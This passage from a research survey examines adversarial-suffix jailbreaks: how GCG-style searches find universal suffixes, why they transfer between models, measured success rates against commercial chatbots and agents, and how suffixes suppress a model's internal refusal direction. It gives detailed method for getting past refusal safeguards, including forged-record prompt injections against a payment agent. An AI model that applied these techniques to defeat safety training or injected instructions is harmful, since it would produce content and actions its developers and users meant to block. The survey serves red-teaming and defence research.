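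GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, also combined gradients with exact checks, but it chose one position in advance and compared swaps only there, whereas GCG compares swaps at every position. This difference raised the success rate on new requests from 35% to 84% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, both methods reached 98%. Llama 2's apparent safety therefore depended heavily on which search method was used, much as Carlini and colleagues had warned.

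### How adding up losses selects for reach

The loss above concerns one request and one model. To find a suffix that works more widely, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for many requests and several source models:

total loss = the sum of L(s) over all requests and all source models

Suppose there are only two losses to add, both of which are now 2.0, and the search is comparing two possible swaps.

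| | First loss | Second loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Candidate A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Candidate B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The search keeps B. An attacker who cared only about the first case would prefer A, which makes the affirmative opening 61% likely there, compared with 37% for B. The average probability over the two cases is 37% for both candidates, so the search selects B only because its effect is more even. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favors a suffix that makes all the affirmative openings likely together, and one very unlikely opening makes the whole product small.

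The loss on a request also can't fall below zero, so once a suffix works well on one request, most further progress has to come from the others. The published suffixes therefore worked widely partly because researchers had searched for suffixes that would.

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using 25 requests but only two to four source models, all versions of Vicuna or Guanaco, another open chatbot. They did not optimize against any commercial chatbot, so any success on those came from transfer.

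### Results on the source models

For the main test of universality, Zou and colleagues optimized each suffix on a single model. The suffix for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model succeeded on all 25 of the original requests and 98% of the 100 new ones. The suffix for the Llama 2 chat model of the same size succeeded on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the new ones. The small gaps show that the suffixes had not simply adapted to the 25 original requests.

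On Llama 2, a single suffix made for 25 requests worked on 84% of the new requests it was tested on. When the researchers ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, only 56% of the searches succeeded. The exact difference may not mean much, because the two tests did not use the same set of requests and the 84% figure comes from one suffix. But if each request depended on a different weakness in the model, the shared suffix should have done worse than the tailored ones. The 25 requests seem to have helped the search find something general about how Llama 2 refuses.

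The 98% result on Vicuna is less impressive than it looks, because the model was never good at refusing. Its developers, a group of university researchers called LMSYS, warned in *Vicuna* (2023) that they had not done enough to guarantee its safety. The scoring was also fairly generous. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, sometimes relying on human judgment, and *AnchorRep* describes their measure as keyword matching. When Nguyen and colleagues later used a stricter judge, the success rate of this type of search fell by more than half.

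### Results on other models

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. While they were discussing their success with Meta's open model, one of them, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked.

For the full test, the researchers optimized two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, using 25 requests each time. They also joined the three suffixes into one long string, then tried all four strings on 388 new requests to five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because all five models received the same requests, the last row of the table averages each column to show overall success.

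| Target model | Request alone | Suffix from four source models | The three suffixes joined | At least one of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |
| Reach over all five | 2.0% | 30.4% | 31.6% | 49.9% |

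In the last column, which Zou and colleagues call the ensemble, a request counts as a success if any of the three short suffixes or the joined one worked on it. The ensemble rate overstates the reach of a single string. If four strings each worked on a different quarter of the requests, the ensemble rate would be 100%. On GPT-3.5, the ensemble succeeded on 336 of the 388 requests and the four-model suffix on 184. On Claude 2, the numbers were 8 and 7.

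The ensemble rate is the relevant one for an attacker who can try four suffixes per request. Four is few enough that this rate also gives some support to the reusable-attack reading. But the claim that one string defeats many models and requests depends on the middle columns, where the success rate is about 30%. The joined string hardly improves on that. It gained 32 points on GPT-3.5 but lost 22 on PaLM 2, and GPT-4 often could not interpret such a long suffix and replied with a request for clarification.

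The rate for PaLM 2 needs a further correction. Its replies varied from one try to the next, so Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. For the GPT and Claude models, they instead made the replies as repeatable as possible. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, and the tries were independent, a rate of 36.1% over eight tries would mean a single-try rate of only about 5.4%. Some requests were surely easier than others, which would make the single-try rate higher, but it could still be far below 36.1%.

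The headline figures also vary within the paper. The results table gives success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but an earlier overview gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction mentions rates of "up to 84%" for the two. The overview also attributes its figures to suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone, whereas the ensemble in the table includes the suffix that used Guanaco. The best single suffix from Vicuna alone had a success rate of 34.3% on GPT-3.5. These discrepancies don't change the overall finding, but the 88% figure for ChatGPT is much higher than any single suffix achieved.

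The suffixes succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several open models that the search had not used, but much less often on ChatGLM-6B. They also succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pythia-12B, but so did a plain instruction to start the answer with an agreement. The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence that the suffixes themselves transfer.

For each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the request and kept the suffix. The attack then succeeded on nearly all of them. The reworded requests might have done better even without a suffix, so these successes can't be attributed entirely to the suffix. Many of the earlier failures seem to have depended on how the request was phrased rather than on what it asked for.

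### Clues to the cause

Zou and colleagues did not look inside the models, but three of their observations bear on why the suffixes transferred.

Transfer was strongest to GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues conjectured that this was because Vicuna imitated ChatGPT. LMSYS had made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, at a training cost of about $300. It trained the model only on the chatbot's replies, so Vicuna learned to reply as ChatGPT would, and attacking it was in part like attacking a copy of ChatGPT. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independent models.

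This can't be the whole explanation. Claude 1 came from a different company, yet the four-model suffix still worked on 37.6% of requests to it, compared with 2.6% for the best suffix from Vicuna alone. Adding Guanaco to the source models seems to have helped greatly, although with so few suffixes the difference could be luck. In another comparison, a suffix optimized on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs did better on average than suffixes from other source models. This suggests that a source model's training data matters. But the conjecture predicts a larger gain on Claude than on other targets, which an average over several targets can't show. Zou and colleagues thought the best test would be to make similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether attacks on the originals improved. Other researchers later took up the idea of testing transfer through distillation.

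The second clue came from running the search for a long time. In the run with four source models, the loss fell quickly at first and then kept falling more slowly. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the run and then declined. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting, in which a suffix gets better on the models it was optimized on while getting worse on others.

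The most likely explanation is that the early swaps exploited weaknesses common to many models and the later ones exploited peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco, just as the triggers found by Wallace and colleagues seemed to exploit both shared and model-specific weaknesses. If so, counting suffixes is not a straightforward way to count flaws.

The last clue is that parts of some suffixes made sense. One contained a fairly clear instruction to repeat the first sentence with a word of agreement, which is close to what the objective rewards. The search started from an arbitrary string, and nothing in it favored readable text. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments were more common when they used several requests and models, but noted that other successful suffixes had much less structure.

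Most of the four-model suffix's effect came from parts of the string other than its meaningful instruction. When the researchers simply told the models to start with an agreement, GPT-3.5 complied with 5.7% of the harmful requests and Claude 1 with none, compared with 47.4% and 37.6% for the suffix. A meaningful instruction could still help a suffix transfer, because every chatbot learns to follow instructions. Developers would struggle to fix this weakness, because they can't remove that ability without ruining the product.

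### Doubts about repair

On the project page, Zou and colleagues wrote that their method could produce a "virtually unlimited" number of attacks and that the nature of deep learning might make such threats inevitable. "There is no obvious solution," Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz (2023) of the New York Times. Anthropic's spokesman said there was more work to do, and OpenAI and Google said they were continuing to improve their safeguards.

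The comparison with image classifiers is a better reason for pessimism than the number of attacks, since the attacks could all exploit one flaw. Zou and colleagues observed that developers almost never use the best defences for image classifiers, because these need too much computing power, reduce ordinary accuracy and stop only a narrow range of attacks. They concluded that researchers should consider alternatives to "posthoc 'repair'" of models that can already produce harmful content, such as changes to the first stage of training. They also cited an argument by Wolf and colleagues that any training which makes a behaviour rarer without removing it will leave some prompt that brings it back.

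This history gave reason to expect that making language models resistant to suffixes would be difficult, but nobody had yet tried hard to do it. Zou and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether adversarial training would work, whether it would make models less capable, and whether more of the usual safety training would partly solve the problem. Filters and adversarial training against suffixes came later.

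The newer model from each company resisted the attack better than the older one, and Claude 2 complied with only 7 of 388 requests when given the four-model suffix. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this trend counted somewhat against their view but suspected it was misleading. GPT-3.5 may have looked especially weak only because Vicuna imitated it, and Claude 2 especially strong because no source model imitated it. They also got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by playing a word game with it before using a suffix. Claude 2's resistance to suffixes made for other models therefore did not show that it would resist an attack aimed directly at it.

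Outside researchers can no longer settle this by testing those models. Anthropic retired the tested version of Claude 1 in November 2024 and Claude 2 in July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI shut down the tested version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and set October 2026 as the end date for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo chat models, according to its *Deprecations* page. Anthropic lists the loss of access for comparative research as a drawback of retiring models.

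Later models are harder to attack this way, to varying degrees. In *AnchorRep*, suffix searches run directly on each model succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral-7B but only 5% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used similar searches to hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes optimized on a small Qwen model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5, on November 30, 2026, as it had earlier retired Claude 2.

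## 2024–2026: When suffixes transfer between models and why

Zou and colleagues had shown that suffixes can transfer between models, but not when to expect it. Their suffixes succeeded far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Since then, researchers have tried suffixes on many more pairs of models and reported success rates from zero to more than 90%. Much of this variation comes from how many suffixes they tried and how well the target model resists attacks of any kind.

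### Universality without transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 search on three groups of source models from the original experiments, made up of Vicuna and Guanaco models. They produced three suffixes for each group, tried all nine on 13 open models, and measured each model's gain over using no suffix.

The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Because Meade and colleagues counted negative gains as zero, this means that no suffix made these models more likely to give a harmful answer. The three were among six models whose developers had used preference optimization for safety, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely. Suffixes transferred to some of the other seven models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but not to OpenChat-3.5-7B. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to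 GPT-4.

They then optimized suffixes on the six preference-trained models. Suffixes from Llama2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa, although Meta had released them as two sizes of the same model. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the suffixes hardly worked on the models they were optimized on. Those optimized on the 13-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average. Of three suffixes optimized on both sizes at once, two got no harmful answers from either.

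A suffix that fails on its own source model is of little use for testing transfer. The searches also had a 24-hour limit, and some did not finish in time. As with the failed searches before 2023, the low rates could be due to robust models, a weak search or both. Meade and colleagues also kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, but in Zou and colleagues' long run, late suffixes with low losses had transferred worse than earlier ones.

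Universality held up much better. Four models had learned to refuse from example answers alone, a method called supervised fine-tuning. On all four, suffixes optimized on 25 requests also worked on 25 new ones from the same collection, and the gain was higher on the new requests than on the original ones. The suffixes also worked on requests from other collections not used in the search, including hate speech and controversial topics, and the gain was clearly smaller on only one of these collections.

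The same method produced suffixes that worked on many kinds of request but often on only one model. ("Not universal" in the paper's title means that the suffixes do not work on every model.) If one suffix defeats refusals about both hate speech and hacking, the model probably refuses both in much the same way. That is evidence of a common weakness within that model, but other models may not have it.

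Meade and colleagues also found that a model can learn to refuse without learning to resist suffixes. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, before any chat training, on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for Llama2-7B-Chat. But a suffix search made rapid progress on the fine-tuned model within the first few steps. Progress was much slower on Llama2-7B-Chat, which was harder to attack.

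The two models had the same base and refused almost the same requests without a suffix, so a test without attacks would have rated them about equally safe. Their difference under attack must come from later training. This is mildly encouraging for developers, because what a model learns from internet text does not by itself determine how vulnerable it is to suffixes.

### The best of fifty suffixes

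A search that usually fails can still produce a widely transferable suffix if the attacker runs it enough times. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran the ordinary search 50 times on each of several open models, with one request per run. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and five models.

Fewer than 10% of the suffixes worked on a wide range of requests, but the best ones worked on a very wide range. On Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Choosing the best suffix also raised transfer to Vicuna from 50% to 94% and to one version of Mistral from 22% to 82%. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 improved but remained fairly low.

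This helps explain why Meade and colleagues found so little transfer. If 10% of suffixes transfer widely, a sample of three has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of containing at least one of them, while a sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The two groups searched in different ways, so 10% may not be the right figure for both. But even on the same models, averaging three suffixes should give very different results from keeping the best of 50.

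The average suffix did better across all 50 requests than on the one request it was made for. This could not happen if each search had found the best possible suffix for its request, so the searches must fall well short of the best. Huang and colleagues found that results varied considerably between repeated runs on the same request, and that some requests produced more universal suffixes than others. They also suspected that the usual goal, making one particular opening of the model's reply likely, is a poor guide to what makes a suffix work.

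In one way, these results are better evidence of a common weakness than the original ones. Zou and colleagues added up losses over many requests, so their search favored universal suffixes from the start. Here each search used only one request, and some of the suffixes were universal anyway. Huang and colleagues selected the best ones afterwards, but selection can only find broad suffixes that already exist. If every request relied on a separate safeguard, there would probably have been no universal suffixes among the 50.

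Huang and colleagues then changed the search objective to also favor suffixes that weakened the source model's internal signal for refusing. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the only source, they found a single suffix that had a 76% success rate on GPT-4o, measured on 50 requests not used to find or choose it.

The 76% does not belong to a nonsense suffix, however. It comes from a version of the attack that starts from readable text written by a person and uses a different search method. Huang and colleagues also reported the other combinations for GPT-4o:

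| Type of attack | Ordinary goal | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token search, as in 2023 | 2% | 22% |
| Search from a readable, hand-written start | 56% | 76% |

The changed goal added 20 percentage points in both rows. Switching to the attack with a readable start added 54 points in both columns, which is most of the 76%. The nonsense strings that made the subject famous succeeded on 22% of requests, or 11 out of 50. Even when Huang and colleagues tried all 50 of their ordinary nonsense suffixes on each request, at least one succeeded on 70% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on only 2% of requests to GPT-4o.

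The version with a readable start also succeeded on 48% to 66% of requests to OpenAI's early reasoning models and 90% of requests to a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell to 56% on a different set of requests with a different judge.

Huang and colleagues computed the refusal signal from Llama 3 alone, yet suffixes that weakened it also worked better on models from other companies. The 20-point gain still suggests that these models refuse in related ways, which would help explain why suffixes transfer.

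### Jailbreak images that do not transfer

Images can also be universal without transferring. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied models that accept images as well as text. They used gradients to optimize images that make a model answer harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. Every image worked for many different requests on the model it was optimized on. An image optimized on one model had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same language model or the same image-processing component.

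Optimizing an image on more models did not help it transfer, although using more models seems to have helped Zou and colleagues' suffixes. An image optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight, including on new requests, but on no model outside the group. The search needed about as many steps for eight models as for one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may leave the search too much freedom. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has about 100 digits, while the number of possible images of the size they used has almost two million digits. With that much room, a search can satisfy eight models separately without finding anything they have in common. A short suffix leaves less room for this, so its length may partly explain why suffixes transfer.

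This fits the earlier signs that long searches start to exploit peculiarities of the source model. But it can't be the full explanation, because image classifiers also have an enormous number of possible inputs, and attacks transfer readily between them. One difference is that attacks on classifiers usually change each pixel only slightly.

The images rarely transferred, but they partly did so between two models that had started out identical before one learned from extra data. Another language model scored the harmfulness of the target's answers, which rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Further training weakened the transfer. An image optimized on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes, when the harmfulness score was about 40% with the image and 30% without an attack.

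Image jailbreaks did not transfer at all between two versions of a model that started out identical but whose developers trained the connector, the component that feeds visual information into the language model, differently. Transfer apparently requires the two models to take in the image in nearly the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer using eight models that closely resembled the target, except when the target was the version with the differently trained connector. They therefore claim only that they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks in most settings despite serious efforts, not that such jailbreaks are impossible.

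### Transfer to newer models

Suffixes optimized on small open models now work much less well on many commercial models than they did in 2023. The clearest measurements come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which tested prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material such as emails and meant to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. The researchers placed optimized strings around the hidden instruction and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out that instruction.

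Researchers optimized adversarial strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and then tested them on seven other models. They optimized some strings for a single task and others for many tasks at once.

| Model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
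| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept a good part of their effect on models in the Qwen family, even those more than 50 times as large, but mostly failed on other models. An attacker's true success rates are lower than the reported ones, because the researchers chose cases in which the strings had worked on the source model.

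The suffixes optimized on many tasks did worse on the source model than those optimized on one task, but better on every other model with a stated success rate. On Qwen3-32B, the many-task suffixes kept about 76% of their success rate on the source model, while the single-task suffixes kept about 40%. A search over many tasks presumably has less opportunity to exploit the details of any one task. Searching for universal suffixes may therefore help transfer, even though a universal suffix doesn't always transfer.

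The low transfer rate on GPT-5 reflects both its differences from Qwen and its general resistance to attack. A second method, which searches for persuasive plain-language injections by querying the target directly, succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B but less than 5% of the time on GPT-5. A model that resists attacks aimed directly at it will also resist most attacks aimed at another model. Every transfer rate therefore depends on both the match between the models and the target's general resistance, and a single number can't separate the two.

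Other reports from 2026 find considerable transfer from small open models, but mostly to older targets. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), one suffix optimized on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the test included the requests used to optimize it. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Vicuna's high rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo again fits the idea that transfer follows lineage.

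*SALSA* (2026) describes a generator that learned to write new suffixes from existing ones for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers tried its suffixes on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and concluded that suffixes reflect a structure that models share, rather than separate solutions for each request. A competing method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models had supplied its training suffixes, which suggests that source models differ in which weaknesses they reveal or how well they reveal them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also confirms that suffixes from open models can work on closed ones.

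Readable attacks seem to transfer between models better than nonsense strings do. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that ordinary-language attacks developed on one open model succeeded at high rates on closed frontier models, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' results on GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that every capable model can interpret the same ordinary language, while the effect of a nonsense string depends more on how a particular model processes unusual token sequences.

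### Narrow attacks with a common cause

But readable attacks do not always transfer. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected attacks that people had written in a public contest to trick an AI payment agent, then replayed them on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. At Levels 2 to 4 of the contest, the agent could pay only approved recipients, and an attack defeated a model if the model sent money to anyone else. (Uchibeke's company sells a product that blocks such payments, but these counts come from runs without it.)

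When Uchibeke replayed only the attacker's last message, 10 of 2,809 attacks defeated a model, and each defeated just one. With the attacker's full sequence of messages, 73 attacks defeated at least one model:

| Models defeated | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 |

No attack defeated more than five of the 14 models. At Level 5, by contrast, 13 attacks each defeated 13 models, but there the agent was instructed to use the payment tool, so the result shows that models follow their instructions rather than that the attacks were good.

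Current models may have more weaknesses in common than this small overlap suggests, because successes were rare overall. The table contains 130 successes among more than 39,000 possible pairs of attack and model. If the successes had been distributed at random, only about three attacks would have worked on more than one model, but 40 did, more than ten times as many.

Most of the successes had one cause, a forged record in the attacker's message that made it look as if the agent had already verified the recipient. The 103 attacks that used such a record account for 111 of the 130 successes. Together they defeated seven of the 14 models, more than any single attack did.

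This is close to the case described earlier, in which models share one flaw but each string works on only a few of them. Seven of the models made the same mistake of trusting a forged record, although counting how many models each attack worked on would suggest that they fail in different ways. Training a model to ignore such records in a user's messages would probably stop most of these attacks, including versions that nobody in the contest had written.

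### Measuring how alike two models are

If transfer depends on how similar two models are, researchers need a way to measure similarity, which Schaeffer and colleagues said they lacked. Angell and colleagues measured it using 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each prompt, and listed the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity. They did the same for the second model and compared the lists:

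similarity = neighbors on both lists ÷ distinct neighbors on either list

Suppose each list had only three entries. For a prompt about pancakes, one model's nearest neighbors are prompts about bread, cake and soup, and the other's are about cake, soup and salad. The lists share two of the four distinct neighbors, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbors in each model, so it can compare models of different sizes. Two random lists of 100 would share about one prompt and have a similarity of about 0.005. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

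Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts, since with harmful ones two models might have looked similar just because both refused.

Angell and colleagues combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Suffixes made up only a small part of these, and the rest included role-play and translation. Each of the 20 models answered every input ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. To decide whether it succeeded on a target model, they used the highest score instead, with a threshold of 0.5. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08, but the attack counts as a success.

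They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. Their measure is how often a jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. This would happen half the time if strength on the source predicted nothing, and usually if it predicted success well.

A suffix's strength on the source model was always a fairly good predictor of transfer between very similar models, but not always between dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, predictions improved more steadily as similarity increased.

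This measures how well an attack's results on one model predict its results on another, not how often attacks succeed. A target model could score very high even if only the few strongest jailbreaks work on it. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the low success rates on GPT-5.

*AnchorRep* directly compares the similarity of models with the success rate of suffixes transferred between them, using harmful prompts and a different measure of similarity. Within model families, the two were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of models identically. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to show slightly less transfer. Three other measures of similarity also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones between them.

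A likely reason is that some target models resist attacks in general much better than others. In the same experiments, suffixes from other models succeeded 34% of the time on Mistral-7B but only 1% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Suffixes from a somewhat dissimilar model will therefore succeed much more often on Mistral than suffixes from a very similar model will on Llama 3. Models in the same family share more of their training, so differences in similarity are more likely to show up.

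Suffixes may not transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves most of the model in place. Suffixes that worked well on the original model had a success rate of zero on the adjusted one. The adjustment was designed to defeat suffixes, so ordinary updates may not have this effect.

Similarity also cannot explain why transfer is sometimes stronger in one direction, as it is between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, because two models are equally similar whichever one the attacker starts from. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks found on smaller or different models did poorly on the largest open model tested, which again suggests that models differ in resistance.

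### Changing the similarity

Similarity and transfer could be correlated without one causing the other. For example, training on much of the same data might lead two models both to process text in similar ways and to have the same weaknesses. To get better evidence about the cause, Angell and colleagues changed how similar models were through distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers.

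They chose three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained the source model on the target's answers to harmless instructions. They also included some of the source model's own refusals, so that it would not lose its ability to refuse. They did not include any of the target's answers to harmful requests.

The similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. When a Qwen model imitated a larger Gemma model, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that their lists of 100 neighbors went from sharing about 44 entries on average to about 59. Transfer also increased in all three pairs. Jailbreaks from the fixed collection that were strong on the source became more likely to work on the target, and so did suffixes that Angell and colleagues optimized on the source after its training.

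This supports what Zou and colleagues had suspected about Vicuna and ChatGPT, with much better controls. It also shows that a model's harmless answers contain information about how to attack it, so an imitator can get some of what they need from those answers even if the model refuses every harmful request.

The target model did not change during the experiment, so its weaknesses stayed the same while the source became a better guide to them. Low transfer between two models therefore doesn't mean that the target is safe from suffixes, because attackers may just not have found a good stand-in for it yet.

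Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a fundamental flaw in how models represent text, and that training models to refuse more firmly will not fix it. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama2-7B-Chat had the same base model and nearly the same refusals as the original, but was much easier to attack. Imitating a model passes on some of how it processes text but not its resistance to suffixes, so safety training can evidently make a large difference even if the representations are similar.

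Distillation may have changed more than each source model's resemblance to the target, and Angell and colleagues compared each source model with itself before the training. Training the same model on answers from an unrelated third model would show how much of the gain in transfer comes from resemblance. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during the training. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one point inside the models, while transfer depends on the whole model.

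*AnchorRep* did the opposite, training models to process harmful prompts less like another model. The success rate of transferred suffixes on Mistral-7B fell from 36% to 1.1%. The training also included a term that strengthened refusal, so this drop alone does not show that similarity causes transfer. When the researchers removed the similarity term and kept the rest, transfer fell to zero, even though the model's similarity to the other model on harmful prompts was about 0.58, twice as high as with the full method. This version also refused 32 percentage points more of the borderline requests in a test of excessive caution. Reducing similarity may therefore have helped preserve the model's usefulness, but it was not necessary for stopping transfer.

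Angell and colleagues connect their results with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar representations of the world. If the hypothesis is right, suffixes should transfer more easily between companies' models as the models improve, other things being equal. The low transfer rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't refute this, because those tests used a small source model and the targets were also hard to attack directly.

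These experiments don't show how many weaknesses a source model comes to share with its target through distillation. Researchers could investigate this by measuring the gain in transfer separately for each type of jailbreak. If distillation made all 33 strategies transfer better by about the same amount, a single common cause would be more likely. If it helped role-play but not suffixes, or the reverse, the two models would probably share several separate weaknesses.

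## 2024–2026: What suffixes do inside a model

Since 2024, researchers have studied what changes inside a model when a suffix works, because success rates don't show whether different suffixes exploit the same weakness. In small open models, successful suffixes have much the same effect. They weaken the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal, apparently by displacing the request's influence on how the model processes the last few tokens before the answer.

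### Activations and attention

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its activation. The list has 1,536 entries in one small Qwen model and 5,120 in a larger one. It passes through a few dozen layers, each of which adds something to it:

new activation = old activation + information from earlier tokens + further processing of the token itself

Each token receives information from earlier tokens through attention. The model computes a weight for every earlier token and adds a weighted mix of the information held there. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

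Information moves between tokens only through attention. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the last input token, which is one of the chat template's markers, so information about the request must reach that token. A suffix can therefore change the first word only by changing what reaches the template tokens.

A model's activation, with its thousands of entries, is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as an activation with two entries would be a point on a sheet of paper. Researchers can check whether the activations for harmful and harmless requests lie in different parts of this space and, if they do, which direction leads from one part to the other.

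### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the refusal direction described earlier. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (6, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r would be (5, 0), because only the first entry separates the two kinds of request. The researchers computed r at every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

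A difference in averages could be a mere by-product of refusal, so they tested what happened when they changed it. To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In the example, this turns (6, 2) into (0, 2). They tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and gave many harmful answers. When the researchers instead added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. One told the user that it could not list the health benefits of yoga because the information might be dangerous.

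Removing the direction did little other damage. Most scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by no more than the margin of error. The exception was a test of truthfulness whose questions cover misinformation and conspiracy theories, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results for Llama 2. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 79.9% of another set of 159 harmful requests. That rate fell to 22.6% when the model also received its default system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% without the prompt and 4.4% with it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen models, but in Llama 2, something besides this direction seems to contribute to safe answers. Arditi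 and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know what the direction represents, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

They then looked at one adversarial suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the requests were alone or had a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

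Changes in attention may help explain how this happened. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took most of their information from the request. With the adversarial suffix, their attention moved to the suffix, and their contribution fell sharply. The random suffixes did not have this effect, so the extra length alone can't explain it. But the experiment covered only one suffix and one model, so the result could easily be a special case.

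### Almost a million trials per model

Ball and colleagues tested the connection with refusal on a much larger scale, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each model, they ran the standard suffix search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its decisions agreed with 98.65% of them.

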